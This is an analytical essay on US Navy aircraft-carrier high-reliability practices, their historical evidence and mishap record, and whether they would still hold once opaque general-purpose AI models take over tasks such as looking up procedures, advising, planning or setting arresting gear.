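# Do aircraft carrier high-reliability practices survive the insertion of opaque AI components?

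## The carrier flight deck and the studies that made it a model of reliability

A high-reliability organization (HRO) does hazardous, complex work under time pressure with far fewer serious failures than one would expect. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea in the second half of the 1980s, largely from observing the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers. Four practices recur in their accounts and in later work. Crews relied on redundancy, meaning a second person, unit or device able to do or check a task if the first fails. They practised deference to expertise, letting the person who knew most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. They trained continuously, and they paid close attention to small failures.

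Crews developed these practices around machinery they could take apart and whose faults they largely knew. A general-purpose AI model is a different kind of part. Whether the practices would still work if such a model did some of the job depends on what the crews did and what they could assume about their equipment.

### Launching, landing and parking aircraft

The flight deck of a large carrier is about a thousand feet long and serves as runway, parking area, fuel station and loading point for weapons, often all at once. Before a launch, sailors remove most of the chains that hold the aircraft down, other crews fuel and arm the planes, and the catapult crews check their machinery. A catapult then brings each aircraft to flying speed in two or three seconds. Steam drives the catapults of the Nimitz-class ships that the Berkeley group knew. The newer Ford class has an electromagnetic system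 that does the same job with entirely different technology, according to *Visual Landing Aids (VLA)*, published by NAVAIR, the Navy command responsible for such equipment.

Landing is harder. The landing strip runs at an angle to the ship's centreline, so an aircraft that fails to stop can take off again without hitting the ones parked ahead. The pilot follows a glide path marked by lights and tries to catch one of several steel cables with a hook under the tail. Each cable runs to an engine below deck, which lets it out against heavy resistance until the aircraft stops. The cables and engines together are called the arresting gear. The deck crew then moves the aircraft out of the way and the engine pulls the cable back for the next landing, which may be a minute later.

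The air officer, known as the air boss, runs flight operations from Primary Flight Control, or Pri-Fly, the ship's control tower. The aircraft handling officer, or handler, decides where each aircraft stands. The U.S. Navy's *Aircraft Handling Officer* also lists the elevators to the hangar below, crashes, and fires among the handler's responsibilities. A landing signal officer (LSO), a pilot standing on a platform beside the landing strip, guides each approach and can order it broken off. Chief petty officers, senior enlisted specialists with long service, are often the main experts on a task. Much younger sailors do most of the physical work.

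A badly parked aircraft can block others until nothing on the deck can move. One of the Berkeley researchers tried parking aircraft on the handler's scale model and jammed the deck so completely that the crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side to clear it. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) tell this story in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, the article on which most later accounts of carrier reliability draw. They also quote a senior officer who compared the ship to a busy airport with a single short, rocking runway and workers about twenty years old, half of them new to aircraft.

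### The Berkeley project

Todd La Porte was a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marine Corps, Gene Rochlin had begun as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts was a psychologist who taught in the business school. Their project began two or three years after the sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, with tight coupling, where one step follows another too fast to leave slack for correcting an error. A flight deck has both. According to the sociologist Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, the group accepted much of this reasoning but was struck that some hazardous organizations were doing far better than it implied.

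The researchers chose their cases because those cases did well. All accounts include the national air traffic control system and the carriers, but they differ on the third case. In the 1987 article it is the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's electricity grid, while Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which Bourrier describes as a later addition. The group never drew a sample of organizations and tested which were reliable. Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field still pick organizations by the outcome they want to explain. Such a study can show which practices accompany a good record, but not that a ship without them would have done worse. This weakness recurs in the later dispute over how good the carrier record was.

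The team followed two ships, USS *Carl Vinson* and USS *Enterprise*, under four captains, through training off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third, USS *Theodore Roosevelt*. Over three years the researchers went aboard for five to ten days at a time. One might work on deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned the tower's job. They typed up field notes every few hours when the pace allowed. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires proved of little value, because they work only if the researcher already knows roughly what is going on. The group published little else about its methods, and Bourrier thinks this contributed marginally to later misreadings. The researchers wanted to describe normal operations, not improve them, at a time when most of the literature described disasters.

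The crew's turnover puzzled the researchers most. Utilities and air traffic control value long training, stable teams and accumulated experience. A carrier replaces half its officers each year and nearly its whole crew about every forty months, and the crew has to rebuild its working organization roughly every eighteen months. It does this during the workup, the months of graded practice at sea before a deployment, but new people keep arriving during the deployment. Even so, there were very few accidents.

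Rochlin and colleagues found three ways the crew kept its knowledge despite the turnover. Chiefs moved between similar ships and took their specialty with them, many officers had served on other carriers, and people left and arrived a few at a time, so someone aboard could nearly always teach the newcomers. The researchers also credited the turnover itself with some of the reliability, since constant teaching makes people re-examine routines that a settled crew would stop noticing. That is plausible, but they had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison.

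Little of this knowledge was written down. Manuals recorded past mistakes and individual tasks, but rarely how the tasks fitted together. This became a problem when the *Carl Vinson* tried to introduce a computer system named ZOG, which could work as intended only if someone first entered nearly complete knowledge of the ship's operations. The researchers later thought this was almost impossible without a large special effort, because probably no one person in the Navy knew it all.

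### Setting the arresting gear

The best-documented example of carrier reliability in the 1987 article is setting the arresting engine, a small task that crews repeated hundreds of times on a busy day. An aircraft of mass *m* landing at speed *v* relative to the deck has kinetic energy ½*mv*², which the engine must absorb over a nearly fixed length of deck *d*. The average stopping force is therefore *mv*²/2*d*, so at the same speed an aircraft twice as heavy needs twice the force. The hydraulic engines of the time produced this force by pushing fluid through a valve, which a crew had to adjust for the weight of each type of aircraft.

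If the arresting engine is set too heavy, the cable can tear out the aircraft's hook, and if it is set too light, the aircraft can roll slowly off the end of the angled deck into the sea. Either error can destroy the aircraft, though smaller errors may only damage the cable or the airframe.

The Navy training text *Control Valve Weight Selector Indicator Circuit* describes how an operator in the tower (Pri-Fly) identifies the type of aircraft on approach and telephones the weight setting to the engine rooms, where a separate team at each of the four engines sets it by hand. An electrical link from each weight selector turns matching dials in Pri-Fly, at the engine control panel and at the edge of the deck, so the Pri-Fly operator can see whether every engine room has responded correctly. The LSO's platform also repeats the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening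 on the same circuit. Experienced listeners hardly follow the words, but they notice anything that does not fit the routine and react almost at once.

The four engines sit in different compartments, so one team's mistake affects one engine. Only a mistake at the point of command, such as calling out the wrong aircraft type, can cause all four to be set incorrectly. Because that would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly separate checks, the tower had further cross-checks of its own.

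The table shows the workload that Rochlin and colleagues reported. The landings for a heavy day and the settings for *Carl Vinson* are calculated from their figures, using four settings per landing.

| | Landings | Engine settings |
|---|---|---|
| A day of heavy flying | 150 to 250 | 600 to 1,000 |
| A deployment of six to eight months | 8,000 to 10,000 | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| *Enterprise*, up to April 1987 | 250,000 | about 1,000,000 |
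| *Carl Vinson*, since commissioning | 70,000 | about 280,000 |

In all those landings on *Enterprise*, no recorded setting error had cost an aircraft. On *Carl Vinson*, nobody could recall any reportable incident. Across the fleet, the researchers estimated about one uncorrected wrong setting with serious consequences per million, and compared this with the chance of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight.

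The estimate rests on the memory of experienced air boatswains (specialists in flight-deck work) and chiefs, who thought that perhaps six or seven serious errors had occurred across the entire US fleet in twenty years. The researchers turned that into a rate without stating how many settings the fleet had made, but a rough check gives a similar answer. *Enterprise*, in service since 1961, had averaged about 10,000 landings a year. A dozen carriers at that pace would make nearly ten million settings in twenty years, so six or seven errors would be about 0.7 per million. The calculation therefore holds if the recollections are accurate. But even a complete count of six or seven is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from two to fourteen errors per twenty years, and a few forgotten cases would raise it.

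The comparison with airlines somewhat favors the ships. An aircraft catches one cable, so errors should be counted per landing, and one serious error per million settings is one per 250,000 landings, or four per million. At that rate, a ship with the history of *Enterprise* would have one such error on average, and a better than one-in-three chance of having none. Its clean record is therefore weak evidence that the true rate was lower than the estimate, and does not rule out even a rate three times higher.

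A more serious gap is that nobody knows how many mistakes the listeners caught, because the Navy did not count a wrong setting as reportable if someone caught and corrected it. The final error rate is the product of two unknowns, how often the first person errs and what share of those errors everyone else misses. One serious error per million settings could mean that the first person errs once in 1,000 settings and the others miss one error in 1,000, or that the first person errs once in 100,000 settings and the others miss one error in ten. Suppose a new component took over the first step and erred once in 100 settings, in ways the crew caught as readily as before. A serious error would then get through once in 100,000 settings in the first case and once in 1,000 in the second. The 1987 figures are not enough to tell which case the researchers observed.

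Finally, some faults would go unnoticed by everyone on the circuit. The training text *Sheaves and Winches* warns that if the cam that opens the valve is out of line, the dial shows the correct weight while the fluid flows at a different rate. Everyone listening would then agree on a reading that did not match what the engine was doing. The crew relies on the maintenance team, which knows about the cam and can check it.

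### From carrier practices to five processes

Roberts lists the early findings of the project as deference to expertise, continuous training, built-in redundancy, the use of many communication channels, and managers who watch decisions made lower down and step in only when something is about to go wrong. Attention to small failures is not on that list as a separate item. It came to the front in 1999, when the organizational theorists Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described what people in such organizations do from moment to moment. They named five processes, which Petitta and Martínez-Córcoles (2022), in *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management*, explain one by one:

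- Preoccupation with failure means treating any error or near miss (an error that was caught or happened to do no harm) as a possible sign of a fault in the whole system. It corresponds directly to the practice of attending to small failures.
- Reluctance to simplify interpretations means seeking out differing views before settling on an explanation. Its closest match is redundancy, when the people who check one another see the work from different places.
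- Sensitivity to operations means keeping an up-to-date picture of the work as it happens, so that people catch problems while they are small. The dozen listeners on the arresting-gear circuit are an example, and so this too falls under redundancy.
- Commitment to resilience means building the ability to improvise and recover when something unexpected happens. Crews acquire it mainly through continuous training and varied job experience.
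- Deference to expertise means that decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem. It matches the practice of the same name.

The fifth process was called "underspecification of structures" in 1999, and Weick and Sutcliffe renamed it in their later book, according to The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the original article. The new name is easier to grasp, but it loses part of the original idea, that the organization deliberately leaves open who will decide. On the flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop operations without asking a superior, had to in the right circumstances, and would not be punished for being wrong.

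The processes and the practices match only loosely. The processes are shared habits of attention, while the practices are arrangements an inspector can look for: who else hears the call, who may stop the landing, how many hours a team has trained, and where a corrected error goes. The practices are more useful for judging a new piece of equipment, because an evaluator can ask what each one requires of the equipment.

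The processes also include a warning about the limits of knowledge. In an example from *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary adapted from Weick and Sutcliffe, staff at Diablo Canyon reminded themselves that they had neither experienced nor deduced every failure mode of their plant, meaning every way a part or procedure could go wrong. Weick and Sutcliffe (2007), in *Managing the Unexpected*, describe the same modesty as a mark of the best HROs. But those plants and ships consisted mostly of parts that engineers had designed for a purpose, and manuals already listed the parts' most common failure modes.

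### General-purpose models and why they are opaque

A general-purpose model is an AI model, usually a large language model, that its developer trained for many tasks rather than for the one at hand. The same model might summarize a maintenance log, answer a question about a procedure or propose a parking plan for the deck.

Such a model is an opaque component because its users cannot say why it gave an output or when it will give a wrong one. Its developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and run a procedure that changes those numbers, over an enormous body of text, until the network predicts the next piece of text well. Further training then favours answers that score well with human or automatic graders. Nobody writes the rule by which the finished model tells one aircraft from another, so when it misidentifies one, there is no rule to check. The developers can read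 every number in the network, but each answer depends on a great many of them, and most of them play a part in many unrelated answers. Researchers can trace some of this computation, but not well enough to predict errors in general. Asking the model for its reasons produces more output from the same network, which may not describe how it reached the answer. Developers therefore learn what a model does mainly by testing it, and tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. A mechanic who finds the misaligned cam in the arresting gear can work out from the design which settings it will make wrong and by how much, but nobody can yet inspect a general-purpose model and list the aircraft it will misidentify.

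## How good the carrier record is, and what it depended on

The carrier practices can survive the arrival of an AI model only if they worked before, and scholars have disagreed for decades about how well they worked. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gave reason to doubt that any set of practices could be enough to prevent accidents.

### Normal accidents

Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed. They thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small, but nobody had planned for them all to happen together.

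Perrow generalized from such cases that interactive complexity leaves operators acting on a wrong picture of what is happening, and tight coupling lets the trouble spread before they can correct it. Backups help less than expected because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest. He also thought the two properties call for opposite kinds of management, because unforeseen combinations require people on the spot to improvise, while fast processes require drilled responses under central control. He concluded that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff. He called such accidents normal because the design makes them inevitable, even if they are rare. Neither a long clean record nor a single crash is therefore enough to settle whether he was right.

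In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan derived predictions from each of the two schools about the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, then searched Cold War history, including the Cuban missile crisis, for accidents and near misses. No weapon had detonated by accident, which fits the optimistic view. But Sagan found many close calls, some of which safety measures had helped to cause, and organizations that had reasons to play them down. He judged that the evidence favoured Perrow.

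Leveson, Dulac and colleagues remarked in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that one could read the same close calls as proof of luck or of strong defences. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how many further barriers stood between each close call and a detonation, and whether a single fault could have defeated them all. The carrier figures have a similar gap because the Navy did not record cases where someone caught a wrong arresting-gear setting.

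### Whether carriers are tightly coupled

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her co-authors think both schools classified their systems badly. Perrow placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet both have good safety records. Mines, refineries and chemical plants have poor records, though he rated their designs as less risky. Perrow conceded that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly by how often they failed.

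In this view, the HRO researchers made the same mistake as Perrow by describing organizations as tightly coupled when they had slack deliberately built into them. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can usually delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere.

Leveson and colleagues also object that the ships were an easy case. La Porte and Paula Consolini had written in 1991 that people in HROs know almost everything technical about their work and that their technical processes are relatively stable. The critics reply that ordinary safety engineering can already reduce risk under those conditions, which most hazardous systems lack. They count only a few major changes to carrier landing in about 75 years. A peacetime carrier also had little reason to trade safety against its mission,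 which was to train, and it could cancel flying in bad weather with little loss. If they are right, an opaque model would remove one of the conditions under which the practices worked, and combat would remove another.

The Berkeley group had already answered some of this. Rochlin and colleagues agreed that civil air traffic controllers stay well away from danger, but thought flying at sea came closer to the limit than anything else they had studied. Two years later, in *The Case for Experiential Knowledge*, Rochlin (1989) again described carrier flying as complex and tightly coupled. He credited its low error rate to spare capacity and to experience that the Navy took care to build up.

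The 1987 article also describes less stability than the critics suggest. After 1946 crews had to relearn how to launch, land and park aircraft for the angled deck, and again for jets, and no manual explained how to fit the new equipment into old routines. Safety also did not always come first in peacetime. The ship carried as many aircraft and spare parts as it could because a combat force needs them, although a less crowded deck would have been much safer.

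The disagreement about coupling is partly about the time span considered. In the last seconds of an approach, nobody can consult anyone. If the LSO breaks off the landing, the pilot can use the next half hour to try again, refuel from a tanker aircraft or, near land, fly to an airfield. A crew far from shore or under attack loses much of that slack.

Mechanics understood the arresting engine and the catapult very well as separate machines, but probably nobody understood the whole ship. Crews learned how the parts worked together through practice, which was useful because each part behaved much the same way from day to day.

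### The long fall in aircraft losses

Naval aviation lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Navy figures in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Most recent statistics instead count Class A mishaps, the Navy's most serious category, which covers accidents that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft, or cause damage above a set cost. That limit rose from $2 million in 2014 to $2.5 million by 2021. As Flying (2021) explains, rising prices for aircraft parts push more accidents over the limit, so the count can rise even if flying has not become more dangerous.

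The table's 2013 figures are from Navy Times' *Navy safety boss grapples with '14 spike in aviation mishaps* (2015), and the later ones are from the Naval Safety Command's official statistics (2026). All years except 1954 are fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

| Year | What the figures count | Number | Per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Aircraft destroyed, Navy and Marine Corps | 776 | above 50 |
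| 2013 | Class A mishaps, Navy crewed aircraft | 4 | 0.48 |
| 2016 to 2025, yearly average | Class A aviation mishaps, Navy | 10.7 | 1.31 |
| 2025 | Class A aviation mishaps, Navy | 12 | 1.60 |
| 2026, to 25 August | Class A aviation mishaps, Navy | 14 | 2.12 |

Less flying explains only a small part of the fall in aircraft losses since 1954. The 776 aircraft lost that year, at a rate of more than fifty per 100,000 flight hours, imply at most about 1.55 million hours of flying. The 2013 figures imply about 830,000 hours for the Navy without the Marine Corps. Flying therefore fell by less than half, while losses fell by a factor of about a hundred.

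New equipment on the ships plausibly explains much of the early improvement. The pilot of a propeller aircraft cut the engine when the LSO gave the signal, but a jet had to land with its power on (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, 2011). On a straight deck, a jet that missed the cables headed under power for the barrier and the aircraft parked beyond it. The angled deck gave it a clear path back into the air. The steam catapult made up for jets' slower acceleration on take-off, and a mirror system showed pilots the correct glide path. The Christian Science Monitor's *How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate* (1980) reported general agreement that these three British inventions had made carrier flying safer. Expert agreement is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it is supported by the fact that each invention addressed a known cause of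 crashes.

Losses kept falling long after the fleet had these inventions, and they also fell in services that have no carriers. *New Flight Safety Record* (Mehuron, 1998) reports 309 Class A flight mishaps across the US armed forces in 1975 and 71 in 1996, while the rate dropped from about 4.3 to 1.5 per 100,000 hours. Better aircraft and engines, better training and standard procedures could all have contributed, and none of these is unique to carriers. The Navy and Marine Corps improved the most in absolute numbers, but their mishap rate did not fall to the Air Force's level until 1988, a year after the Berkeley article appeared.

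The contribution of training is the hardest to isolate because training changed along with the aircraft. Even the value of flight simulators was disputed in 1980. The contribution of the HRO practices is no easier to isolate from these numbers. The Berkeley researchers observed the practices in the 1980s, after most of the fall had happened, and no one made comparable observations on a flight deck in 1954. The practices may have mattered a great deal, or they may mainly have prevented misuse of equipment that was already safer, and the statistics are compatible with both.

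The recent trend is less favourable. The Navy had sixteen Class A aviation mishaps in fiscal 2026, the most in a decade (Ceder 2026, *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*). Counts this small vary a lot by chance. If mishaps occurred randomly, at the average of 10.7 a year, about one year in thirteen would have sixteen or more. The rate per flight hour is more worrying, since by late August it was about 60 percent above the ten-year average.

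None of these figures covers carriers alone. They include helicopters and aircraft based ashore, and they leave out some carrier losses. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* explains that a jet that fell overboard from USS *Harry S. Truman* in April 2025 did not count as a mishap. Seeing how reliability fails on a carrier requires looking at individual cases.

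### A workup two weeks short

Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose workup the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish its training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. It passed, but the referees had to adapt their evaluation procedures. The researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, and the crew was openly unhappy with its performance, which hurt morale for some time afterwards.

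No accident followed, and "visibly higher" is the judgment of observers who did not count errors. The case is still useful because, unlike most of the 1987 material, it comes close to a comparison. The ships, equipment and procedures were the usual kind, and the main change was less time to practise.

In a note to the same passage, the researchers mention that *Enterprise* had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. They suggest that a difficult exercise, combining two that were usually separate, may have contributed.

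One member of the group also watched a new Nimitz-class carrier come out of the shipyard, and was struck by how much its crew had to learn before it could begin serious flying. The shipbuilders had set up the handler's deck model at right angles to the actual deck, which made it hard to relate the two, and the model blocked the handler's view from the only window. The first crew could not park aircraft effectively. The equipment was new and in perfect working order, but the crew still needed time to find out what was wrong with its arrangement.

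### The losses around *Harry S. Truman* and *Nimitz*

*Truman* was deployed from September 2024 to May 2025, much of it in combat in the Red Sea, and lost three F/A-18 Super Hornets. It also collided with a merchant ship near Port Said, after which the Navy relieved its captain. The Navy published four investigations in December 2025, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives their main findings.

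On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, an escort of the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*, mistook a returning Super Hornet for an enemy and shot it down. It also fired on a second jet and missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Neither incident caused a death or major injury.

The investigators found that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the strike group, that the group lacked cohesion, and that the cruiser's crew had not given "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when someone is about to make a mistake. Task & Purpose (2025) reported that the investigators judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), they also described a long pattern of rushed training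 and failed equipment. The finding about training closely resembles the 1987 warning about workups, except that these ships had to learn to work together while under threat.

The loss on 28 April 2025 comes nearest to Perrow's pattern. *Truman* was turning hard to evade a ballistic missile when a Super Hornet and its tow tractor slid out of the hangar into the sea. The aircraft's brakes had failed, and the bridge, flight deck control and hangar control had not communicated well enough. The investigators found that everyone had acted within standard procedures. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* reports that they did not consider the turn excessive and thought proper communication could have saved the aircraft. Better communication is the sort of remedy HRO researchers would recommend, so the case is not evidence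 for one school over the other.

The third jet was lost on 6 May 2025, when one of the four cables in the arresting gear, the system whose settings the Berkeley group had counted, failed during a landing and the jet went over the side. The crew had not installed the proper washer in a sheave damper, a device that softens the first pull on the cable. Fine Day Radio's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that, without the washer, a connecting pin worked its way out over at least fifty landings until it broke. The investigators also blamed poor maintenance, understaffing, limited knowledge, insufficient training, and the pace of combat operations. The strike group's commander wrote that leaders at all levels had let maintenance of the gear decline to "abject failure".

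The accident is consistent with the 1987 estimate of about one serious setting error in a million, because the crew had set the engine correctly. That estimate covers only setting errors. A dozen people listening to the settings can catch a wrong aircraft type but not a moving pin. Only an inspection could have found the fault, and the crew had at least fifty landings in which to make one. The design was old and the missing washer's purpose was known, but this crew's knowledge of the gear had declined, and it had less time to maintain it.

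Combat explains only part of this, as Leveson and colleagues would expect. Training and compliance with procedures had begun to erode well before the hardest part of the deployment, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Easy access to Wi-Fi, an influence from outside the flight deck, may also have contributed. Investigators of a jet mishap concluded that it was weakening crews' commitment to professional excellence, as Seck (2025) reported in *Is carrier Wi-Fi distracting sailors?*. Their conclusion is an impression and would be hard to measure, but it concerns equipment that nobody would have thought to assess for its effect on flying.

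The USS *Nimitz* crashes are much less informative. In October 2025 a helicopter and a Super Hornet from the ship crashed into the South China Sea within thirty minutes of each other, and rescuers recovered all five crew members, according to PBS's *Navy loses two aircraft from USS Nimitz aircraft carrier within 30 minutes*. The Navy raised both wrecks that December, when the causes were still unknown. The timing suggests a common cause but could be coincidence, and the crashes are not evidence about any practice until investigators establish what happened.

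In the most recent carrier case, on 28 September 2026, an EA-18G Growler, an electronic-warfare jet, had a mishap while USS *Dwight D. Eisenhower* was landing aircraft off Virginia. *USS Dwight D. Eisenhower returns to port after aircraft mishap* (Ceder, 2026) reports that eight service members were injured.

### What the record depended on

Rochlin and colleagues warned in 1987 that the Navy could not keep a carrier "on a shelf" until it needed one, because the crew needed enough time at sea to keep rebuilding its skill. Their best evidence is the shortened workup. The *Gettysburg* investigation also supports the warning, with a case in which the cruiser and the carrier group had not practised enough together.

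The ship also needed experienced people, above all the chiefs who taught the newcomers. A carrier with too few chiefs can have the same manuals and as many people on each circuit, but fewer of them will notice when something is wrong. The Navy's summary lists the limited knowledge and understaffing of *Truman*'s arresting-gear team among the causes.

Slack is easier to lose without noticing. The 1987 article describes two sources of spare capacity on a crowded ship. Some units normally worked below their limit so that they could take over if another failed, and many officers and senior sailors knew a second job they could do in an emergency. Both look like waste to anyone trying to save money. When maintenance crews struggle to fit repairs between flights, as they did on *Truman*, this reserve is already gone. The researchers also called the Navy a "can-do" organization that is reluctant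 to admit it is not ready until matters are serious, so crews may not report a shortage of slack.

New technology can use up slack as well. Rochlin's 1989 paper reports that operators in several of the organizations feared that more capable equipment would take away their spare capacity and their chance to learn from small errors, leaving them without the experience to act when an automated system failed. Errors might then become rarer but more serious. This was a fear and not yet a finding, but an AI model expected to save labour would give managers a reason to remove the people and time on which the practices depended.

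The last condition was that the crew knew its equipment. Sailors set the arresting engines by hand and plotted radar data with grease pencils, and they generally changed a method only after some unit had shown at sea that the new one was better. This conservatism was partly mere tradition, as the researchers acknowledged, but it gave people time to learn how a machine fails. *Truman*'s crew could in principle have known how the sheave damper fails, because the Navy knew. Neither the crew nor the developer yet has that knowledge of a general-purpose model, and more sea time, chiefs and slack can supply only the part that comes from watching the model make mistakes.

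## Choosing the job the software is given

A captain cannot make the crew as familiar with a general-purpose model as they are with an arresting engine, but can decide what they use it for. That decision comes first because it determines how many people could notice a wrong output and how much time they would have to do so.

### Looking up, advising, planning and acting

Software on a ship can look things up, advise a person who then decides, draw up a plan for others to carry out, or act on equipment directly. The times in the table are rough estimates based on 1980s flight-deck routines.

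| Job | Example | Time before an error can reach an aircraft | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up | Finding the steps for refitting a part of the arresting gear | Hours to weeks | The mechanic, if the manual is open, and later an inspector |
| Advising | Suggesting which aircraft should land first | Minutes | The officer who decides, if the fuel figures also come from somewhere else |
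| Planning | Drafting the next day's flying | Hours, or minutes if a breakdown upsets the plan | Each unit that has to carry out the plan |
| Acting | Setting the arresting engine for the next aircraft | Under a minute | People who see or hear the setting, and the LSO, who can break off the landing |

An error that causes harm slowly can still be hard to catch. The missing washer on *Truman* went unnoticed for at least fifty landings before it caused the loss of a jet. If a mechanic follows a wrong instruction from a look-up tool, the crew may have weeks to correct the mistake, but probably nobody will look at the part again until the next inspection.

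Looking up instructions can also be urgent. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick proposes a tool that finds the right instructions when smoke is filling a compartment or flooding is spreading. (The XO, or executive officer, is a ship's second-in-command.) An error would then reach the sailor within a minute or so, when it would be very hard to check.

Babick, a retired naval officer who works for the AI vendor EdgeRunner, wants such a tool to use only approved documents and to run without a satellite link. Running without the link may suit his employer, but the reason for it is sound, since an enemy can jam a ship's signals or use them to find the ship. Limiting the tool to approved documents keeps out other sources, but a language model can still misstate an approved page, so the sailor needs to see the page itself.

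Rochlin and colleagues found that in the 1980s, officers from many units settled the next day's flying by arguing about it, in person and by telephone. Each resisted demands that would endanger their own unit and pressed the others for support. A superior imposed a decision only in the rare case of deadlock. The people a bad plan would hurt could therefore challenge it before it took effect. If software delivers a finished plan, the units may carry it out without arguing, which would remove this check.

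The line between advising and acting is the easiest to cross without noticing. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. Paul Scharre describes the case in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Patriot's software misidentified the Tornado as a missile that attacks radars. A person had to approve every shot, and the operator accepted the identification. The radio system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves should have exposed the mistake, but the Army already knew from exercises that it worked very badly.

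The Patriot software formally only advised, but in practice it chose the target because the operator had no working second source of information. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, can have the same result even when a second source works. An evaluator should therefore ask what the person in charge can see apart from the software's output, and whether there is time to look at it.

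### ZOG and AIRPLAN on USS *Carl Vinson*

The earliest well-documented trial of AI on a carrier took place in 1983 on USS *Carl Vinson*, one of the ships the Berkeley group later studied. ZOG, developed with Carnegie Mellon University, was a network of linked screens on 28 desktop computers around the ship. Users moved between screens by choosing from menus, so beginners didn't have to learn commands. The crew used it for elevator repair instructions, schedules and, from that summer, electronic mail.

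ZOG's developers had not planned some of its most useful applications. One sailor typed in a third to a half of *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a standard reference book, and officers on the bridge often consulted it to learn about the ships sailing with them. The new head of the weapons department, who had only one day with his predecessor, told Navy evaluators that without ZOG he would have had no information on where the department's plans stood. In these cases people used ZOG to look things up, and it helped with the turnover that had puzzled the Berkeley researchers.

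AIRPLAN, which ran on five of the ZOG computers, was an expert system, a program that applies rules written by human specialists. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded it. AIRPLAN advised the air operations officers, who must decide what to do when a returning aircraft runs low on fuel, for instance after a failed landing or because the deck is blocked. The officers can let it land first, send it to a tanker aircraft, or divert it to an airfield within range. Each choice can make things worse for the other aircraft.

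Officers had been tracking all this with greaseboards, telephones and loudspeakers. With AIRPLAN, someone typed in the state of each aircraft, and the program then estimated its remaining fuel, every five minutes in the holding pattern and every minute on approach. It starred any aircraft within ten minutes of needing a tanker. It could also compare the fuel of all the waiting aircraft and propose a new landing order, which the officers could accept or ignore. By the end of the cruise it held emergency procedures for four types of aircraft, and these remained available in the printed manuals.

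The crew ran AIRPLAN during nearly all flight operations, and its output became important to the ship's management. The bridge and the admiral's staff could read each aircraft's status on a screen, so many telephone calls stopped and the air operations officers had less information to handle. With fewer calls, though, there may have been fewer chances to catch errors by overhearing them, as experienced people did on the arresting-gear circuit.

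It is not known whether AIRPLAN gave good advice. The evaluators did not assess the advice, and they kept their logging software off AIRPLAN's five computers to avoid slowing the system. The evidence in its favour is that the crew kept using it and that programmers put a lot of work into making it more dependable.

The rest of ZOG had fewer users. The evaluators counted 19 on their first visit, including the four officers who managed the project, and 30 main users on the second. The incomplete logs show 413 hours of activity and 2,964 idle hours, so people used the computers for about 12 percent of the recorded time.

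Unreliable equipment was one reason. Computers were out of service 14 percent of the time, mostly because of failed network boards, power supplies, memory boards and monitors. The crew stripped three machines for parts to keep the others running, until a $92,000 shipment of spares arrived in late August. Heat, vibration and unprotected ship's power may have contributed, but the evaluators had similar trouble with two machines in a laboratory ashore. The software was worse, and on the first visit the system crashed in almost every session the evaluators watched, though it usually came back in about two minutes.

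At least everyone could see these failures, and an officer with a dead screen knows to go back to the greaseboard. Babick asks that shipboard AI fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice". ZOG met that standard by accident, but a language model does not meet it if its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

ZOG's other problem was the amount of information people had to enter. Its designers planned to organize the system around the ship's manual of organization and regulations. Users would break their duties down into smaller and smaller steps until the screens showed how all the jobs on the ship fitted together. The crew developed the manual far beyond what is usual on a ship, but did not reach the planned level of detail, partly for lack of time. More time might not have helped because, as Rochlin and colleagues noted, probably no one person knew it all. AIRPLAN needed much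 less information because its rules covered one narrow problem and experienced officers could state them.

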